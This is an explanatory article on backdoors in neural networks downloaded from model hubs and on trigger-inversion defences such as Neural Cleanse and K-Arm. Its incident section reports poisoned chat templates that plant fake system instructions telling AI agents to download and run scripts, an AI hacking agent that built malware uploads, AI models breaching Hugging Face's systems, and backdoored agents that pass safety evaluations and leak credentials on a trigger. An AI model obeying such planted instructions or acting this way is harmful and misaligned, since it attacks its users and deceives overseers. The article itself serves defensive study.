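# Backdoor trigger inversion as a defence for neural networks downloaded from model hubs

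## Backdoors, triggers and what a developer who downloads a model can check

Someone who controls a neural network's training can give it a backdoor, which much of the literature calls a Trojan. This is a hidden rule that makes the network produce an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network behaves normally. Backdoor trigger inversion examines a trained network for such a rule by working back from the network to a pattern that activates it. The method matters most to developers who download trained networks from model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face. The training data often does not come with the download, so the network itself is most of what they can inspect.

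Researchers usually test backdoor defences on images, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on these defences. An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the function computes, until its predictions agree with the labels on a large set of example pictures.

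The standard illustration of a backdoor is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. On ordinary photographs the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When the yellow square was on a stop sign, the network classified the sign as a speed limit 90.3% of the time. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. "Speed limit" is the target label in this example, the class that a backdoored classifier outputs when the trigger is present.

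### How a trigger changes an image

A short formula covers stickers and many other triggers. In the notation of Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, the poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, an array with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. The trigger pattern t and the weights α, which lie between 0 and 1, are arrays of the same size. The symbol ⊙ means that the arrays multiply entry by entry. Where α is 0, the original pixel stays, and where α is 1, the trigger's pixel replaces it. For a sticker, α is 1 inside the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Values in between mix the two pixels. If a pixel has the value 200, the trigger has 50 there and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, a change that is hard to see. An array like α, which selects some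 entries and leaves out the rest, is called a mask.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters in this way. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% means 500 altered ones. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates in defence papers. A low rate helps hide the altered images from anyone who looks through the training data, but a developer who downloads only the finished model doesn't have that data to inspect.

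Most experiments use all-to-one attacks, in which every triggered input has the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the model assigns each triggered image to the class listed after its true class, so a defender has no single target label to find.

### Six attacks that serve as test cases

Xu and colleagues tested their defences against six attacks. Three of these use a fixed trigger, meaning every image receives the same pattern.

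The BadNets patch is a small opaque square, 2 by 2 pixels in their version for CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, which lays a faint second picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, over the whole image, with α at the same small value everywhere. The label-consistent attack (LC), from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), also uses a fixed patch. Its new feature is that every poisoned training picture carries a label that looks right to a human reviewer. Someone who has only the trained model cannot see this difference.

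In the remaining three attacks, the change varies from image to image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the picture very slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of shades in each colour channel, to 32 by default, and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that no visible bands appear. The change varies most in the input-aware attack (IAD) from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), which uses a second network to draw a separate pattern for each image. A pattern drawn for one image rarely works on another. When Nguyen and Tran applied mismatched patterns to CIFAR-10 images, the backdoored classifier still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time.

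WaNet and BppAttack are not a perfect fit for the second group, because each applies one fixed rule (the same warp, the same reduction in shades) to every image. They still belong there for a defender's purposes, because the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image, and no single pair of α and t reproduces it on every image. IAD was designed to vary its trigger for this reason. "Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack" argues that a universal trigger is an attack's weak point, since a defender can estimate it by optimisation and then check it on a handful of clean images.

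Input-specific triggers also tend to be harder to see. Wang and colleagues asked people to pick out altered pictures mixed with originals. Participants were wrong 5.0% of the time for patches, 30.9% for WaNet and 49.4% for BppAttack. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

### Why an accuracy test does not find a backdoor

Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of ordinary inputs that a backdoored classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs for which it gives the attacker's chosen output.

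Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the backdoor's target label is "airplane". If the model classifies 9,200 of the clean pictures correctly, its BA is 92%. If it classifies 8,910 of the 9,000 pictures that do not show airplanes as "airplane" when they carry the trigger, the ASR is 99%.

Leaving out the real airplanes follows Turner and colleagues' definition. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) keep them in and say that the difference is small, especially when the ASR is close to 100%. The difference is larger once a defence has worked. Suppose that after the repair only 90 of the 9,000 other pictures are still classified as "airplane". The first definition gives an ASR of 1%. The second also counts the real airplanes that the model recognises, perhaps 920 of them, and gives 1,010 out of 10,000, or 10.1%. Xu and colleagues treat a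 defence as having failed if the ASR stays above 10%, so with ten classes the choice of definition could decide whether a defence counts as a failure.

Before applying any defence, they measured the following figures on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network:

| Attack | Change to the image | Trigger | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small opaque square | fixed | 92.82 | 99.88 |
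| Blended | faint noise over the whole image | fixed | 93.08 | 97.31 |
| LC | small opaque square | fixed | 94.65 | 88.83 |
| WaNet | slight warp | input-specific | 94.53 | 99.59 |
| IAD | separate pattern for each image | input-specific | 94.07 | 99.41 |
| BppAttack | fewer shades, dithered | input-specific | 93.88 | 99.99 |

A developer who tested any of these six networks on ordinary photographs would see an accuracy of 93% to 95% and no reason to suspect a problem. The photographs do not contain the trigger, so they never activate the hidden rule, and testing on more of them would not reveal it.

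A backdoor changes a model's accuracy too little for a downloader to detect it that way. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor reached 94.88% accuracy and its backdoored counterpart 94.54%. Clean networks with other architectures ranged from 94.21% to 95.35%, so architecture affected accuracy more than the backdoor did. The downloader also has no clean version of the model to compare with. In some of the handwritten-digit networks that Gu and colleagues backdoored, the error on clean images was even slightly lower than in the network without a backdoor. Their attack required good accuracy on the user's own test set, since a user would reject a model that fell short.

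### What the defender has to work with

Research on inversion usually assumes that the defender has the complete model, including its weights, and a small set of clean, correctly labelled samples. With the weights, the defender can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, and use them to guide a search for triggers.

Xu and colleagues set that stock at 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and report that their methods still performed well with 1%. They drew the samples from the training set. Abad and colleagues object to this practice because people who download from a hub seldom have any of the original training data. They argue that a fairer test would use fresh samples of the same general kind. A developer vetting a traffic-sign model can photograph and label some signs, but the photographs will not match the training set exactly,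 so published results may be somewhat optimistic for that developer.

The defender has no training data to search for poisoned images and no example of a triggered input. The defender also does not know the trigger, the target label, the type of attack, or whether the model contains a backdoor at all. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, made much the same assumptions. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme did so because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or nothing of how those models were made.

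Popovic and colleagues assume the developer has less access and can run the model but not inspect its weights, as with a model behind an online interface. Such a developer cannot compute gradients and has to search for a trigger by trial and error. A developer who has downloaded the weights can compute gradients, so this restriction does not apply.

### What trigger inversion is for

Trigger inversion means using the model itself to reconstruct a trigger that activates its backdoor. A developer who recovers one can flag the model and refuse to deploy it. If the model is worth keeping, the developer can try unlearning, which means fine-tuning the network (training it a little further) on images that carry the recovered trigger but have their correct labels, to break the link between trigger and target. Or the developer can leave the network unchanged and use input purification, which alters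 each input before it reaches the model so that any trigger in it stops working. The main alternative for detection is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues describe such weight analysis as fast and best suited to smaller models. Inversion takes far more computation, but they judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew.

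Some inversion methods search for a trigger among pixels. Others search among the network's internal activations, which requires splitting the network in two. The feature extractor, S_a, consists of the earlier layers and turns an image into a large array of activations. The final classifier, S_b, turns those activations into class probabilities, so the whole network is f(x) = S_b(S_a(x)). Feature space is the space of S_a's outputs. Xu and colleagues split the network after the last convolutional layer, a type of layer that scans an image for local patterns. Two images that look identical to a person can be far apart in feature space.

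A backdoor can show up in a network's activations. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer in one of their traffic-sign networks, separately for clean images and for images with the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the rest.

Developers often keep a downloaded network's feature extractor and attach a new classifier for a new task, as Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *TrojanZoo*. Gu and colleagues then tested this with a backdoored American network, keeping its convolutional layers and retraining the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger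 in the American network still responded to it in the Swedish one.

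## How tampered models reach developers through model hubs

Gu and colleagues built both the tampered American network and the Swedish network that inherited its flaw. On a model hub, one person uploads a model and a stranger downloads it, adapts it to a new task and often uploads the result for others to use. Attackers exploited this several times in 2026, but most of the incidents that made the news were of a kind that trigger inversion cannot detect.

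### Malicious files and learned backdoors

A model on a hub is a folder of files, the largest of which hold the weights. The folder usually also has a configuration file and, for a language model, a chat template, which is a small script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some folders also include Python code for building the network. Any of these files can contain malicious code that runs on the developer's computer or inserts instructions into the conversation, even if the weights are sound. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* treats malicious code in a download as similar to other malware, and points to the field's history of using insecure file formats such as pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run any code that its creator put in it.

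A learned backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so the files don't need to contain an extra program. The backdoor does harm when the trigger appears in an input, not when a developer loads the files.

News reports often use the word "backdoor" both for a trigger trained into a model and for malicious code hidden in a model file. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the security firms JFrog and ReversingLabs found models with "hidden backdoors" on Hugging Face in 2024. When ReversingLabs took apart malicious models it had discovered, it found Python code inside pickle files.

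Trigger inversion can find only learned backdoors, because it examines the function that the weights compute. A program appended to a model file leaves that function unchanged. So does a malicious chat template, even one activated by a trigger phrase, because the phrase is in the template's script and not in the weights. A developer can find the phrase by reading the template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study of such templates, assumes that the rest of the file, including the weights, is legitimate.

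### What security researchers have caught on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims may be well below the figure in the title. Downloads had risen to 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026), an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

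All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. An account named Mir2k uploaded two of them with a Windows program appended after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software never reads. On 26 November the account replaced the models' clean chat templates with ones that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command line. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam.

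The three models from the other account, timdedid, contained no hidden program. When a user's message included the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction telling any AI agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. The phrase works much like a backdoor trigger, except that anyone can read it in the template. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on them.

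Both attacks used hidden programs and poisoned templates, and neither needed a learned backdoor. The scan could not have found a learned backdoor, because Malspark's tool checks templates and surplus bytes without running the model. Its result therefore doesn't show whether the weights in the other 3.27 million repositories contain backdoors.

The count of five does not cover everything malicious on the site. Protect AI, a firm that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, has reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web. Those models are about 1.3% of the more than four million it examined. Protect AI's category is much broader than Malspark's and may include harmless files.

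On 24 November, JFrog reported a malicious upload to Hugging Face that contained no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published what looked like a tuned version of Meta's Llama, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran if a developer loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on, a setting that lets a library run Python code from the repository. The fake also carried the program in two pickle files and tried to run code through its chat template, so it could still infect older or less carefully configured software with the setting off. JFrog concluded that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the fake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine, which published its own database password.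 Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake, this time with no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is meant to stop a library from running a repository's own Python code. In diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, the setting was not reliable until May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that the security firm Zafran found in the library, which has about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could get the loader to run code that the check had missed. In one version of the attack, an empty setting made the loader look for and run a file called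 `None.py`, which the check did not flag. In another, the attacker changed the configuration file during the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May. The article does not mention any attack that used the flaws.

An intruder who got into the hub itself could alter models that developers already trust. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

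### Learned backdoors outside research

Researchers have shown that learned backdoors can be put into public models, but none of these reports describes one put there by an attacker. Microsoft researchers built a backdoor called Lazarus by editing a model's weights. The company has not observed attackers using that technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

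The absence of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because the tools that hubs run on every upload cannot detect a learned backdoor. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, compares the functions that a pickle file calls with a list of dangerous ones. It can miss even malicious code. ReversingLabs notes that Checkmarx researchers found dangerous functions missing from the list, and that Picklescan could not properly scan broken pickle files. A learned backdoor calls no functions. It consists of slightly different numbers in the same arrays, and a weight of 0.021 looks no more suspicious than one of 0.013. The tampered file can have the same format and size as a clean one. Malspark's tool can rebuild an infected GGUF file without the hidden program, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a learned backdoor would survive. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, concludes that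 learned backdoors also escape code review and software inventories, the lists of components that companies keep for security checks.

Comparing the file with the original model is more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas the Lazarus edit makes large changes to the weights of a few neurons, fewer than ten in Microsoft's demonstration. Microsoft therefore recommends checking every model against the base model it claims to come from. This requires a trustworthy copy of the original. It would probably also work less well on a backdoor trained in by ordinary fine-tuning, because the changes would be spread across many weights. Tools that look for the backdoor itself, such as the scanner for language models in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), do not need the original.

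Researchers have shown repeatedly that planting a learned backdoor is easy. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model and ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*How abliterated models can get you pwned*). When the trigger phrase appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (slabb, 2026) puts the cost at under $50. In July, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported a similar experiment that took about an hour and cost less than $100. Mada tampered with five open-weight models so that they inserted malicious code into particular software projects, and found the method reliable whatever the model's architecture (*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*).

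### How one tampered model affects others

Few developers train a large model from scratch. Most modify a base model that someone else has published, so a backdoor in the base model can reach every model derived from it. How the backdoor carries over depends on the kind of modification.

Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to the base model's weights, so a backdoor in those weights survives unless the adjustments happen to undo it. Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. It may still weaken by accident as the weights around it change.

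An adapter is a smaller file that stores only the change. In the common type called LoRA, D is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter made from a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training the adapter leaves W unchanged, so a developer who trains one on a tampered base still runs every tampered weight. An adapter can also contain a backdoor in D, which then reaches everyone who installs it. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage check for such backdoors before deployment.

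Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, W, and get W + D and W + E. The average is W + D/2 + E/2. The merged model keeps all of W, including any backdoor in it, but only half of D, so a backdoor that only the first developer introduced may or may not still work.

This arithmetic shows how a backdoor can spread, but not how often it does. The Swedish traffic-sign experiment provides real but limited evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues kept all of the tampered convolutional layers, which made the backdoor more likely to survive. They also tested only one small image classifier, so the result does not establish how many descendants of a popular language model would inherit its backdoor, or whether the attacker could still control their behaviour.

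### How strong the case for concern is

The argument that developers should worry about learned backdoors has four premises: developers often reuse models made by strangers, they have few ways to check where a model came from, ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor, and attackers have something to gain from planting one.

There is strong evidence that models are widely reused. Hugging Face has millions of public models, and Splunk counts hundreds of thousands of public GGUF files there and elsewhere. Modified versions are part of ordinary use. ProjectDiscovery notes that Hugging Face has "abliterated" builds of most popular open models, edited to no longer refuse requests. Coding agents can also run on such models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) points out that Codex has built-in support for two programs that run models locally. However, individual download counts are poor evidence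 of reuse because attackers can inflate them.

In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's list of top trending projects, with a description copied almost word for word from the real one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that its loading script installed password-stealing malware. The repository showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought this figure was "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The fake's rise suggests that many developers don't check who published a model.

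*With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. They advise companies to verify a model's cryptographic signature, which proves that the file is the one its publisher released, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. A signature doesn't help if the publisher's own model was already tampered with, and Microsoft warns that a compromised account or development pipeline would give an attacker the access that Lazarus needs. Neither the guidance nor the fake OpenAI release shows how many public models have a valid signature.

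The claim that ordinary tests miss backdoors has the best experimental support of the four. Xu and colleagues' six backdoored image networks all looked normal on clean pictures, and Reese and colleagues describe backdoors as dormant during normal testing. With Lazarus, an agent behaved normally through standard safety evaluations. The claim covers only ordinary tests. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous edits when asked to audit the weights, and trigger inversion is a test designed to find backdoors.

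The evidence that attackers benefit from learned backdoors is the weakest. Planting one takes few resources, and ProjectDiscovery's model shows that an attacker can use one to steal something valuable. Yet the attackers whom Malspark, JFrog and HiddenLayer caught all used malicious files, plausibly because malware benefits the attacker as soon as the victim runs it. With a learned backdoor, the attacker has to wait until the victim puts the model to work and the trigger reaches it, which in the stop-sign attack requires someone to put a sticker on a sign.

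AI agents reduce this disadvantage. In one Lazarus example, a change of date set off the backdoor, so the attacker did not have to deliver a trigger. The agent then downloaded and ran the attacker's code with the permissions it already had. File attacks are also becoming harder in some respects. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, block malicious pickle files by default, and the newer safetensors format rejects files with extra bytes at the end. Attackers who can no longer hide a program in a model's files would have more reason to tamper with its weights.

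## Searching for a small patch that flips every image: Neural Cleanse and its successors

A backdoor in the weights leaves no suspicious file behind, but it makes the model easier to fool into predicting one particular class. To make a clean ten-class classifier label every picture "airplane", a single fixed change to the pictures must be large enough to outweigh the features that identify each cat or truck. In a backdoored model, changing a few pixels may be enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors, and most later trigger inversion methods for images build on it.

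Let δ(y) be the size of the smallest change that, applied in the same way to every image, makes the model output label y. If a trigger of size |T| sends every image to y, then δ(y) is at most |T|, because the trigger is itself such a change. The method also assumes that |T| is much smaller than δ for every other label. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has a reason to keep the trigger small, but nothing forces the attacker to do so, and most of the method's failures come from this assumption.

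### A mask and a pattern for each class

Neural Cleanse treats every class in turn as a candidate for the target label. For a candidate y, it searches for the mask α and the pattern t that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · ‖α‖₁

over a set of clean images x, where x′ is x with the trigger applied. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term, ‖α‖₁, is the sum of the mask's entries. Neural Cleanse uses one mask value per pixel for all colour channels, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

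Without the second term, the search could set α to 1 everywhere and paste a picture of an airplane over every image. That would work on any model, so it would reveal nothing about backdoors. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks until it no longer changes the prediction. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still flips more than 99% of the clean images to label y.

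The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the program stamps the current pattern on some clean images, computes the gradients, and moves the entries of α and t in the direction that lowers the total. The attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between because gradient descent requires quantities that vary smoothly. The search produces one mask for each class.

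### Deciding whether a mask is unusually small

Suppose the search on a ten-class model produces masks of these invented sizes: 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 99, 101 and 22. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 1, 3 and 76, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Each mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 7.41, so the smallest mask scores 76 / 7.41, or about 10.3.

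Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here the last class is far above the threshold. The largest mask, 110, has an index of only 1.6, and a mask that large would not be flagged at any index.

The medians matter because an outlier distorts the mean and the standard deviation. For these ten sizes the mean is 91.1 and the standard deviation is 23.8, which would put the smallest mask only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten values, none can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, however small the mask.

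According to Wang and colleagues, a point with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure applies to one label at a time. If mask sizes in a clean model were normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and a clean model with ten classes would be falsely flagged about one time in five. Actual mask sizes are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that an index of 2.1 is weak evidence of a backdoor.

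### What Neural Cleanse found

The first tests went better than that calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues examined six backdoored networks and their six clean counterparts. They made four of the backdoored networks with the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier project, Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all six clean ones were below 2. The method classified the networks the same way when the clean images came from half of the test set instead of the training set.

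They also compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones. For each trigger, they identified the 1% of neurons in a late layer that matter most. The last column below gives the number of neurons that the two groups share, divided by the number in either group.

| Network | Classes | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
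| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared somewhere else, was 6 to 11 times smaller, and relied on mostly different neurons. The search looks for the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's. This difference doesn't matter for flagging a model but could matter for repairing one, although fine-tuning on the recovered triggers did bring the planted triggers' success rate below 7% in all six networks.

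The method also flagged some labels that no attacker had targeted, 23 in the YouTube Face network and one in the Trojan Attack network with the square. Both networks did contain a backdoor, so the method still classified them correctly. But six networks and two attacks are a small sample, and the method did much worse in later tests on models from the TrojAI competition.

### Too many classes to search one by one

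Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, identical on every image, and effective on images of every class. It also assumes that the attacker targeted only a few labels, since an outlier test needs a normal majority to compare with. If five of the ten masks in the invented example had size 22, the anomaly index of those five would drop from 10.3 to 0.67. In practice, the test broke down with a smaller share of targets. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors with separate triggers for up to three of the ten digits, and the test became unreliable on traffic signs once more than eight of the 43 labels were targets. The search still recovered the right triggers in the traffic sign case, so a developer who looked at the recovered patterns could still have noticed something wrong.

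The method also assumes that the defender has clean images and enough computing time. The search took 14.6 seconds per label on the YouTube Face network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels, and up to 17 days on the more complicated face networks. The search takes much longer if the trigger works only on images of one class, as when a sticker affects only stop signs. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 999,000 pairs for a network with 1,000 classes.

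Wang and colleagues proposed a shortcut that stops every search after about ten steps, keeps the 100 labels with the smallest masks, and finishes only those, plus a random sample of other labels for comparison. This reduced the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours and still found the target label. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, had poor results with a version of it on models from rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition. Roughly half of these models had backdoors, and the shortcut classified 51% to 58% of them correctly, little better than chance. In some models, the true target's mask was still one of the larger ones after the first few steps, so the shortcut discarded that label.

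Their own method, K-Arm, never discards a candidate for a slow start. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem about a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each "arm" is one unfinished search, either for a trigger that works on all classes or for one that works on a particular source class. The procedure has four steps:

1. A cheap screening removes unpromising arms. In a backdoored model, the target label tends to get a fairly high score even on clean images, because training paired that label with pictures of every kind. For triggers meant to work on all classes, K-Arm keeps a label only if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this left about 20 labels.
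2. Every remaining arm gets two rounds of optimisation, where a round means finding a smaller working mask than before.
3. From then on, K-Arm works on one arm at a time. It usually picks the arm with the best score, which rewards a mask that has been shrinking quickly and one that is already small. With probability 0.3 it picks an arm at random, so a slow starter gets another chance.
4. When time runs out or a mask is small enough, K-Arm compares the smallest one with a fixed threshold, which was 300 for the TrojAI models. It does not use an outlier test.

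In round 1 of TrojAI, where models had few classes, K-Arm classified 90% of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 72%. In the later rounds, Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per model. K-Arm took between 204 and 341 seconds and reached 89% to 91% accuracy, helped by an extra check for natural features that resemble triggers. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to see whether they push images towards one label. On ImageNet models with a trigger that worked on all classes, K-Arm took 224 seconds and Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours.

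Most of this speed comes from the screening step, which an attacker can undermine. Shen and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that kept the target label's score low on clean images. A penalty strong enough to cut K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 40% also cut the networks' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, which a user would probably notice. Even without such countermeasures, in about 10% of a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the target label's mask never became the smallest, however long the search ran.

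### Getting a small patch out of the search

K-Arm decides where to search but keeps Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern. Tao, Shen and colleagues argued in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that this pair is a problem because the objective multiplies one by the other. For a single pixel, x′ = (1 − α)x + αt, where x is the original colour, α is the mask value and t is the pattern's colour. The derivative of x′ is α with respect to t, and t − x with respect to α. The search can easily get stuck because it gets almost no information about which colour to use when α is near 0, and almost none about whether the pixel belongs in the mask when t is close to x.

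In practice, Neural Cleanse's optimisation gets stuck on triggers that are faint and spread out. Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean CIFAR-10 network to find a pattern that would make the network classify airplanes as dogs. The resulting pattern changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and fooled the network 66% of the time. The faint changes contributed to this, since success fell quickly once the researchers had removed all but about 150 of the changed pixels. Their own method fooled the network 83% of the time with 39 pixels.

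That method has no mask and gives each colour value of a pixel two adjustable numbers, one for brightening it and one for darkening it. An S-shaped function, ½(tanh(b) + 1), turns each number b into a fraction of the maximum change. The curve is flat at both ends, so a pixel can stay at "no change" unless changing it would lower the loss substantially. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would have "no change" at its steepest point, in the middle, where few pixels would stay. The penalty adds up the two fractions over all pixels.

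The difference is largest on bigger images. To make a clean ImageNet network classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 of roughly 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new pictures. The pixel method changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%. Over eight pairs of classes, the average success rate was 42.25% for Neural Cleanse and 62.26% for the pixel method. Because these networks were clean, the figures measure how well each method optimises and are weak evidence of how well it detects backdoors. When Tao and colleagues put their optimiser into K-Arm, detection accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by only two percentage points, from close to 90%.

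A mask of size 20 could be a compact sticker or 20 separate dots, and a penalty on size does not distinguish between them. An attacker who wants a physical sticker will use a compact patch. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added a term that penalises scattered masks without restricting the shape of the patch. It treats the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value, at first entirely under water. As the water level drops, each peak emerges as an island, and later the islands join. An island's persistence is the drop in water level between its appearance and its merger with a taller one. The penalty is the sum of the squared persistences of all islands except the most persistent. If a mask has peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 with a pass of height 0.2 between them, the second island contributes (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. The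 search can reduce this by flattening the lower peak or by raising the pass until the two form a single patch.

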